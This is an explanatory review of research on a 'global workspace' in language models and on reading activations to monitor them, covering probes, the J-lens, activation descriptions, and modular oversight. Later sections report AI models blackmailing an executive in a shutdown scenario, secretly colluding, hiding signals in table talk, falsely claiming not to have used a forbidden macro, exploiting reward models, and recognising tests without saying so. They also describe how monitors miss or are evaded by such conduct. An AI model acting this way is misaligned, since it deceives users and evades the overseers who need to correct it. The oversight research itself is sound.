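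The residual stream seemed to meet only some of these conditions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that attention heads compress information into subspaces that all later layers can read, but only within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. It was less clear that the stream has limited capacity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, describes the worry that transformers show "no attentional competition over a limited-capacity bottleneck".

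In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, David Chalmers doubted that every system needs such a bottleneck. He argued that the brain needs a selective clearing-house "to avoid overloading brain systems with information", but that a high-capacity AI system might share information widely without one. That description fits the whole residual vector quite well. If Claude still keeps a small set of widely read concepts, a shortage of space may not be the reason.

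Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini looked for a workspace outside the network, in language agents, which are programs built around a language model. They argued that these agents might easily meet the conditions of global workspace theory if they don't already.

### Repeating the experiments on open models

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda and two other researchers tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand and had to write new test questions.

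| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts behind prompts in other languages | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Unstated associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
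| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most. In Claude, swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect in earlier layers than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number of legs. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept did not take effect earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda describes an alternative explanation, in which a model gets Paris by adding a general direction for French things to a direction for capital cities. Changing "France" would then change the answer even though the model had never worked out the country first.

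Nanda thinks the Qwen questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could come from experimental mistakes or Qwen being a weaker model. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. The results show that the J-lens finds unstated concepts in Qwen and that changing some of them changes its output, but they don't yet confirm that Qwen uses these concepts as steps in its reasoning.

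In a new result, the team found that the lens often showed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these phrases. When a line read like prose but broke off like verse, the phrases appeared first and "song" or "poem" soon after. Pushing activations away from the phrases' directions made Qwen miss jokes. It answered the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. Removing the directions had little effect, so the stronger edit may have worked partly by disrupting the model. If the finding holds up, the J-space can contain a description of what the model is trying to do, as well as the concepts it is working with.

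Two informal posts report on other models. *Models are blind outside the J-space NLAs aren't* found that J-lens directions accounted for 6.1% of the squared length of concept vectors in Llama 3.3 70B, close to the 6–7% Anthropic found in Claude. But the Llama figure uses the top 200 directions of the Jacobian, while Anthropic's uses 16 J-lens vectors chosen for each concept. In a stream of width 8,192, any 200 dimensions would contain 2.4% of a random vector's squared length on average. The similar percentages are therefore little evidence of whether the two J-spaces are alike.

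*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested models with 124 to 255 million parameters. The J-lens did worse in every comparison, and its disadvantage in predicting future tokens grew with model size. According to the post, a lens can score well on such tests just by predicting commas and other common tokens. Models this small can do very little multi-step reasoning, so they may have few intermediate concepts for the lens to find.

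### Do the layers form three blocks?

Anthropic divides Claude's layers into an early "sensory" part, the workspace layers and a late "motor" part that prepares the output. Some of the evidence comes from comparing how different layers arrange their J-lens vectors. Let X and Y hold the vectors of two layers, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. Their similarity, called centred kernel alignment or CKA, is

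CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars again mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A chart comparing selected layers of Sonnet 4.5 with one another shows three distinct blocks.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel considers this chart one of the most important results, because the method computes each layer's vectors separately and doesn't force layers to resemble one another. Hoel also presents charts for a range of open models, which somebody else made with Anthropic's published code. These charts lack the three sharp blocks, though Hoel calls the results early and says they aren't an exact replication. Nanda's chart for Qwen has four or five bands, two or three of which overlap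 within the workspace layers. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers made them look sharper.

The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the differences. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* compares two lenses for a model called Inkling, each computed from a separate set of 125 prompts. Their median similarity at the same layer was 0.997.

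Hoel argues that a workspace needs contents that stay comparable from layer to layer. CKA is an imperfect test of this because it ignores rotation. Two layers could have a CKA of 1 while representing "spider" along different directions, and a neuron that read one direction would miss the other. Nearby layers could also share a concept even if representations change gradually across the model. The charts are better evidence about whether the workspace layers have clear boundaries than about how many components read the J-space.

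### Selective access in vision-language models

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied nine models that process both images and text, three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. They use "conscious" to refer only to functional properties. Their version of the J-lens also covers the image encoder, the part that processes a picture before the language model receives it.

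To test selection, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 photographs with three questions each. Each question was about a different object, described by colour or position rather than by name. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer if the right object ranked above the other two for all three questions. If the questions had no effect, the same object would rank first every time and the score would be zero. The score was near zero in the early layers of the language model and rose sharply in later ones. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions explains only a small part of the effect.

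The questions also affected details that nobody had asked about. When a picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, asking about the object on the left made both "cup" and "blue" easier to read. Telling the model to ignore the book and name the other object made "book" much harder to read than a direct question did, although the model answered "cup" both times. So the task helps determine which concepts become readable. This doesn't show that the concepts compete for room, since "cup" can rise in rank while "book" remains in the vector.

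Huang and Wang then tested different concepts by showing the model a Canadian flag and asking for the country's capital. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Canada" and "Australia", the model still answered "Ottawa". They then chose 25 J-lens directions for each country, including "maple" for Canada, and replaced the part of the activation along these directions with the same part from a run on the Australian flag. This time the model answered "Canberra".

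In tests with many pairs of flags, five well-chosen directions per country were enough to change nearly all the model's answers about capitals, while about eight directions for different forms of the country's name changed fewer than half. The model's representation of a concept therefore includes much more than the vector for its name, and swapping single J-lens vectors probably underestimates how widely a model uses the concept. With larger sets of directions, the same edit changed most answers about currencies, continents and other facts, though it worked less reliably for telephone codes.

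Another experiment tested whether the model needs these directions. Huang and Wang ran the question about the capital once with the flag and once with a grey image. Copying the part of the activations along 35 country directions from the flag run into the grey run produced the right capital in about 85% of cases. But copying the same part from the grey run into the flag run seldom made the answer wrong. The directions were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. In all three model families, larger models depended on them less.

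This is evidence against a bottleneck, because information about the country must also reach the answer by other routes. Anthropic's ablation impaired two-step reasoning in Claude far more, but it removed the strongest J-lens directions at every position, regardless of what they represented.

The nine models had similar abilities but different layouts. In Gemma, the J-lens vectors kept a similar arrangement through much of the language model, while in Qwen and DeepSeek the arrangement varied more between layers. Huang and Wang report that in all three families, concepts became easier to read and selection improved within the workspace layers. Part of this agreement comes from the method, since they used such readings to help locate those layers.

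They also trained a small connector between an existing image encoder and an existing language model. Concepts became readable early in training, while the ability to reliably pick out the ones a question calls for developed later.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three possible claims about Claude. The weakest is that it has a privileged set of representations, which it can report, control and reason with. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters and how the rest of the model uses it. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the sense of global workspace theory, meaning that it connects modules and broadcasts to all of them.

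Butlin and the other reviewers find strong evidence for a privileged set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. When Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 17, 21, 42 and 49 in turn, so earlier contents evidently influence later ones. The relay heads are a possible shared mechanism, but their scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. To be convinced, the reviewers would want to see heads that carry more of the J-space, and carry it more accurately.

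They also describe how a set could exist without a stream. Some concepts might be widely available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. The J-lens would still list them together, because it picks out anything that makes a future word more likely.

The case for a full workspace is even weaker. Anthropic's researchers say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules in Claude. Without them, it is unclear what global broadcast would mean, since many small circuits may never read the J-space. But Butlin and colleagues don't object to the name, and point out that the brain may not match the textbook picture either.

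They suggest that the J-space only approximates the real store, which they call the W-space, and that the W-space might have one representation for each concept instead of one for each token. The flag experiments support this idea, because a few directions chosen from the model's activations worked better than a longer list of names.

### Depth instead of recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache see closer parallels with the brain, including reportability, limited capacity, wide connections, and the division between flexible reasoning and routine processing. They are especially interested that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing the model to have a workspace. Ignition remains unproven, and they see the lack of recurrence as a key difference. In the brain, loops between regions keep a content active and strengthen the circuits that first detected it, but a transformer has no such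 loops within a forward pass.

There are two partial replies to the objection that a transformer lacks the brain's recurrence. Successive layers could play the role of successive moments in the brain, as they seem to in mental arithmetic. A language model also reads its own output, which creates a loop from one token to the next. The key-value cache adds information to this loop, because heads at a new position can retrieve J-space content from earlier ones. But the cache passes information only to higher layers, so a concept can't strengthen the circuits that produced it unless the model writes it in its output. *From cacophony to hierarchy* accepts the J-space as a workspace within one forward pass but says that this doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories require.

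One proposed test concerns holding information over a delay. People can learn that one event predicts another without being aware of the link if the two events overlap, but they seem to need awareness if there is a gap. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey designed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's completions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help Claude hold information over a delay, even without loops like the brain's.

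Models with built-in recurrence would be a more direct test. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that run the same layers repeatedly, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) examines Mamba models.

### Does reportability make the result trivial?

Hoel's main objection is that the J-lens starts from reportability. If a theory defines the workspace as whatever a system can report, and reports are also the evidence for the workspace, the evidence can never contradict the theory. In Hoel's simpler descriptions of the main results, broadcast may only mean that later layers tend to use information that is easy to report, and ignition may only mean that the model settles on an interpretation. The logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to say, captures "much of the workspace-like structure", according to Anthropic's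 paper. The paper also calls its boundary between the workspace and the output layers "somewhat post-hoc".

This objection is strongest for the experiments on verbal report, where the method makes success likely. It is weaker for the reasoning experiments, which could have failed because a direction might make a model say "France" without affecting its answer about the capital. When Anthropic's researchers swapped number words in Claude at ordinary strength, the related answers never changed as predicted. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which author Claude named but not the language it used to continue the passage, and reportability alone doesn't predict that difference. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also reject the claim that the result is trivial, because it wasn't obvious in advance that J-lens vectors would have all these effects.

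Hoel's second argument is based on substitution. If an open model behaves much like Claude but lacks its three-part structure, a theory that ties consciousness to that structure must treat the two differently even though their reports are alike. This problem doesn't arise for a claim about function, because an open model that solved the same tasks without a J-space would show only that there is more than one way to solve them.

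### What remains without the name

Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space", or working memory, but takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace. The argument for a cognitive space doesn't depend on neuroscience. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass, a model has to store the 7 in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. If many circuits produce and use the same concept, it is efficient to represent it along one consistent direction, just as programmers agree on a format for data that several programs share. A concept that only one circuit uses doesn't need a shared direction. Models commonly use a concept by saying it, so a lens based on future words can find many of the shared directions.

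Ostrow and colleagues likewise compare what the J-lens finds to working memory and remain agnostic about the global workspace. The term "working memory" involves fewer assumptions about modules and ignition, but it may suggest a fixed number of slots, which nobody has demonstrated in Claude. The workspace theory has also helped researchers design experiments, including the test with gaps between words. Nanda agrees that the theory seems to have made some useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into explanations that come after the results.

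The best-supported claim is that Claude represents some unspoken concepts along directions that several functions can use, and that changing these concepts changes its conclusions. This claim doesn't depend on calling the system a global workspace. The evidence also supports the claim that much routine processing can do without these concepts. For other models, the evidence supports a more limited claim, that the J-lens finds meaningful concepts in several open families and that, at least in the vision-language models, the question affects which concepts are easiest to read. Other parts of global workspace theory, namely separate modules, all-or-none entry and a fixed capacity, still need their own evidence.

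## What can a monitor learn by reading the stream?

A monitor checks a running model for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a plan to deceive the user. By reading the residual stream, it can detect things that never appear in the model's output. If the stream is a broadcast medium, its content is available to many later components, so a monitor should be able to read it at many layers. A monitor would only need to read at a single point to cover everything if the stream were a true bottleneck.

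### Where to read

When a model processes a text, the streams at all positions after any layer, such as layer 20, contain all the information that the later layers have to work with. But a monitor that reads only those streams misses whatever the model computes later, and it may be unable to decode what earlier layers wrote. The final vector at the last position is a much narrower bottleneck, but it mostly represents the next token, not the reasons for choosing it.

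For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes what the J-lens showed as Claude Opus 4.5 mentally worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list around layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100. The next, 42, got there about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. No single layer had all three at the top.

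*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the J-lens to look for answers that a small model, Minerva-7B, represented but didn't give. It found them on 14 prompts in the first 35% of the model's depth, 23 between 35% and 61%, 25 between 61% and 94%, and 17 in the last layers. Some of these answers were readable in every range, as the broadcast picture predicts, but a monitor that read only the early or final layers would have found fewer of them.

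### Probes in Gemini

Some properties of a text are stable enough that a monitor can detect them from one layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini.

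The simplest probe gives the stream h at each token a score,

s = w · h + b

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. It then averages the scores over the whole text and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. This works badly for long texts. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests:

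| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

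The simple probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, but another probe found most of them at the same layer, so the information was in the stream. The monitor missed them because of how it combined its readings. Using the highest running average of a simple probe's scores reduced the miss rate on these prompts to 1.7%, but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts to 13.6%.

A probe needs very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model used as a monitor. But even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 short requests were an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

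A second monitor can check the requests whose probe scores are least certain. Sending the least certain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

### Reading without labels

A probe detects only the property its developers labelled examples for. The J-lens, which needs no labels, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, so it can reveal a concern that nobody thought to look for.

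Using the lens also takes little compute, at one matrix multiplication per layer for each activation. Building it takes more, since each prompt in the average requires about as many backward passes through the model as the stream has dimensions. Nanda's team reports in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that it built a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight processors, using four prompts.

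Reading the output is harder. The top ten words at 14 layers for each of 2,000 tokens come to 280,000 words, and somebody has to decide which matter. Nanda suggests giving the lists to another language model.

Neither method proves that the model uses what the monitor finds. A probe can pick up information in the stream that has no effect on the answer. The J-lens is based on effects on the output, but it averages them over many contexts, so a word can appear in the lens without affecting the task, as "Spanish" did when Claude continued a Spanish passage.

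Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compared the two kinds of monitor on one task. Four copies of a model work together, and in some runs two of them have secret instructions to collude. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the lens's top ten in at least one workspace layer. So did 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions, which means a monitor that flagged any such word would flag a third of the honest agents. Words for remorse distinguished the two groups better, appearing for 51 colluding agents and three honest ones.

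To detect collusion without a list of suspicious words, Molinari and Bettineschi look for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. If "deceive" accounts for 9% of one agent's J-space weights and 4% of another's, the pair scores √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06 for that concept. The method then subtracts the average score of pairs that combine one of these agents with an outsider. If the concept accounts for 6% of the weights in each of the four agents, the result is zero.

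AUC is the probability that a run with collusion gets a higher score than a run without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over four models, the detector had an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples of collusion. When the agents had different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers, the detector fell to 0.519 and the probes to 0.729. Honest agents with related jobs also share concepts, which violates the detector's main assumption. The detector also had only one reading from each agent in these scenarios, compared with three in the others.

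### Activations described in sentences

A list of words doesn't say how the concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces the difference between the original vector h and the rebuilt one, ĥ:

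‖h − ĥ‖²

The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variance, far more than the J-space part of an activation accounts for. However, the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's own text never mentioned this.

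The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, and further training didn't make these claims rarer. A description of a passage on Korean history might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

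They also used the method to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and marked the transcript as test-aware if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

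The rule is sensitive to small errors because a false description at one token in a thousand would make it flag about 5% of transcripts. It can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remarks didn't mention a test.

The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way up often named particular habits the model had learned in order to score well, but they didn't mention reward models, so a monitor at that layer could detect the habits but not the reason for them.

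Activation oracles are a related method, in which a language model answers questions about an activation. A researcher can ask about a specific concern, but the question also gives the oracle a hint from which it can invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an informal test on a model's summary of a film that got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of those were false. Asking the model itself about the details worked about as well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the activations. More specific answers can also bring more errors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026),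 hallucination scores rose at first as training improved, probably because the oracles made more claims that could be wrong.

### A test with known answers

Normally nobody knows whether a model has recognised a test, so it is hard to say how often a monitor is right. To make this known, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its response whenever it believes it is being tested, and to mention neither the sign nor the test in its reasoning.

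The sign depends strongly on how the model represents its situation. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model it was in a test raised the rate of § from 5% to 94%. Telling it that it was not in a test brought the rate below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this.

They then tried to predict the § sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all the monitors on the original model, so that none could learn what § meant. The median AUC over four datasets was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best J-lens measure and 0.63 for the best activation oracle. The probe and J-lens figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of ten probes and the best of 22 J-lens measures, read at the best position. The best J-lens measure compared the weight of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment. Its AUC was 0.82 on ordinary user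 conversations but 0.52, about chance, on a set of prompts designed to trigger test awareness.

The probes worked best just before the model began to reason. Further into the reasoning, they were close to chance on two of the four datasets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' blackmail result suggests the same pattern. A sign of test awareness at one position may be missing from later ones if attention heads don't copy it there.

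The label is also limited because the sign mostly follows the exam-like format of a question and hardly changes with hints that somebody is testing the model's ethics. A monitor built to detect suspicion about the user's motives would score badly here even if it worked. Monitors from the original model may also work poorly on the retrained one. Still, the exam format is an obvious cue, so weak results here are a reason to doubt stronger claims about subtler cues.

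### A prompt injection and a blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to cases from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, an auditing program let Claude Opus 4.5 choose what to search for, and it looked up recent research on interpretability. The program returned fake results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team and releasing unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported progress in the field that it had made up.

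While Claude was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Claude had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate the model. Someone who saw only the answer could have concluded that Claude had overlooked them. When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens showed words such as "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

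In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail". When the model reached the shutdown announcement, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial.

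Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", from the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without those directions. Removing them reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 altered runs, up from none. In most of the altered runs it still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

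Nanda objects that the ablation may have worked by changing what the model wrote. A model that has written "this is a test" will probably continue differently from one that hasn't. Barring those words from the output would also make the written remarks rarer, and the rest of the reasoning might change too. If the ablation worked this way, the experiment would show the effect of omitting the sentence rather than of removing the model's internal representation of being tested.

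Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If all 13 of the altered model's attempts came in runs where it didn't mention a test, it attempted blackmail in about 7% of those runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs is about 2%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they came from only six prompts, and the runs that didn't mention a test may have come mostly from prompts that seldom lead to blackmail. Blocking mentions of a test from the output without changing the activations would separate the two explanations better.

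The prompt injection impressed Nanda more because it was an explanation that wouldn't have come to mind on a first reading of the transcript. Nanda considers the J-lens useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something but less useful for confirming them. If the lens showed signs of test awareness that a model hadn't mentioned, Nanda would consider it moderately more likely that the model had recognised the test.

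Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even for questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a model without this training, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. Nanda considers this strong evidence that the lens is useful for generating hypotheses, but warns that such training may make a model represent the implanted topic all the time. Undesirable behavior that developed in ordinary training might be harder to find.

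### What monitors can miss

Well-practised behaviour may never enter the J-space. Claude kept its lines to a regular width without any number appearing in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough. A probe could still detect it outside the J-space, but only if the probe were trained on labelled examples of that behaviour.

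The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no one-token name. It shows "prompt" and "injection" as separate words, and the reader has to connect them. A plan may have no short name. Even a clear word can be ambiguous. For example, "blackmail" could mean that the model is considering blackmail, has noticed the opportunity for it, or is about to refuse.

False positives have several sources. An honest agent may think about deception because detecting it is part of its task, and some lens readings make no sense to anyone. The more words and positions a monitor checks, the more often it will find something suspicious by coincidence. Nanda expects many false alarms and would like someone to measure how common they are.

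The stream itself also limits a monitor, because interference from many stronger features can hide a faint warning sign. Neither a simple probe nor the J-lens can recover features that take several layers of computation to decode. Stress tests, including those by Kramár and colleagues, have also shown that activation monitors can be evaded.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is worth monitoring as well as the stream. A result from the last layer can't return to an earlier one within a single pass, so the model has to write it down to use it again.

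Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and each step needs the previous step's result and a layer of its own. A model with 60 layers can't complete the task in one pass, so it has to write intermediate results into the text at least three times. The text is a true bottleneck for such long serial work, because everything that continues the chain has to go through it one token at a time.

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than a vector of 4,096 numbers. Nanda argues that needing more steps gives models a reason to write down their intermediate results, especially on the hardest tasks. The ablation of Claude's J-space supports this, since it hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working. A monitor that reads the text can therefore see some of the steps that would otherwise have to pass through the J-space.

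A model can make a short judgement without writing it down. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% of cases for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. These figures show that a drop in written remarks is poor evidence that a model has become less aware of tests. They don't prove that Opus 4.6 suspected tests without saying so, because being asked may prompt a model to notice something it had missed.

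In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this. A calculation this short fits into a single forward pass, so the written text contained no trace of it.

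Text can also carry a message that an outside reader doesn't recognise. In a card game that Molinari and Bettineschi studied, one agent used cheerful or gloomy table talk to tell its partner whether the card count was high or low. The talk looked harmless, but the partner's activations often revealed the message, because its J-space contained words associated with the right count. When the researchers swapped the directions for "hot" and "negative" in the J-space, the partner read 57% of the negative hands as hot, up from 2%.

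As models improve, they may be able to take more steps in a single pass, so less of their reasoning would have to go through the text. Nanda doesn't expect monitoring written reasoning to work forever.

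## Could oversight be built around modules and a narrow shared channel?

Monitors for existing models have to work with whatever internal structure training produced. Developers could instead build a model that is easier to oversee. One approach is modular oversight, which splits a system into parts so that an overseer can inspect or limit what passes between them. Suppose one part reads a company's documents, a second makes plans and a third runs commands. If the planner can reach the part that runs commands only through short messages, the overseer can read each message and stop a plan to delete the security logs before any command runs.

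This works under three conditions. All traffic between the parts has to use the channel, or a plan could reach the third part unseen. The channel has to be narrow enough for the overseer to check everything in it. Its contents also have to be readable, so the overseer can tell what a message will make its recipient do.

### The ordinary residual stream

An ordinary transformer meets the first condition if we treat the whole residual stream as the channel, since its components have no other way to communicate across layers. But the stream isn't narrow, and researchers can read only some of its contents. The J-space comes closer to being narrow and readable, but much of the information bypasses it. For example, Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. In the vision-language models that Huang and Wang studied, removing the readable directions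 for a country seldom stopped the model from naming the capital.

The stream also has no built-in partitions, so any component can write to or read from any direction. Many heads in GPT-2 don't read one another's output, but this separation comes only from their trained weights, and further training could change it.

The stream also does not record which component wrote what. If one head adds (0, 2, 0) and another adds (0, 1, 0), later components receive only the sum, (0, 3, 0). A researcher can separate the two writes by logging every component's output, but not from the vector alone.

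*The Cognitive Workspace Transformer* (GVP, 2026) replaces the residual stream of a small language model with a structured one. At each position, each of the eight layers has 48 private numbers, a 16-number "billboard" that later layers can read, and a 16-number tag that identifies the layer. All layers share a hub of 256 numbers. Attention computes its keys and values only from the hub, so private contents can't move directly to other positions.

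The model depends heavily on the hub. Erasing it raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 28 to 2,341, while erasing the private areas raised it to 48. The model's final perplexity was 29.5, compared with 30.7 for an ordinary transformer with as many parameters. But the model runs its last two layers several times on each token, and without these repeats its perplexity was 36.3, so the structure alone may not explain the gain. The hub, like the ordinary stream, adds up the writes of all layers, so an overseer can tell for certain which layer wrote a message only from the billboards.

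### How narrow could a channel be?

The following upper limits compare three things an overseer might read at one position:

| Channel | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| A residual vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each | 65,536 bits |
| An unordered list of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 330 bits |
| One output token from the same vocabulary | about 17 bits |

The second figure, log₂ C(100,000, 25), is the number of bits needed to specify one set of 25 tokens out of 100,000. Such a set resembles the J-space content of a typical activation in Claude, and its limit in bits is about 200 times lower than the whole vector's.

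These figures are maximums, not measurements of how much information is actually carried. Real text carries far less than 17 bits per token because much of it is predictable. The figure for the list excludes how strongly each token is active, and recording 25 strengths at 8 bits each would add 200 bits.

Even a short, readable list can carry a hidden message. If each of the 25 tokens had one interchangeable variant, such as "Limit" for "limit", the choice of variants could carry 25 bits, more than an output token carries.

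### Shared workspaces

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built a narrow channel into neural networks by making specialist modules share a few memory slots. At each step, the slots take in a weighted average of what the specialists offer:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from the current slots, the keys K and values V come from the specialists, and d is the length of a key. The weights for each slot sum to one, so giving one specialist more weight leaves less for the others. In a stricter version, only the few specialists with the highest scores can write to the slots. All specialists then read from the updated slots. In the transformer version, each position counts as a specialist, and the workspace replaces attention between positions.

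A limited workspace helped on some tasks. In a network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls, the average squared error was 0.083 when modules communicated in pairs. It fell to 0.035 with a workspace of five slots, but was 0.135 with two slots and 0.080 with ten. On a video task that required tracking a hidden object, the workspace raised a transformer's accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%, about as much as results varied between runs.

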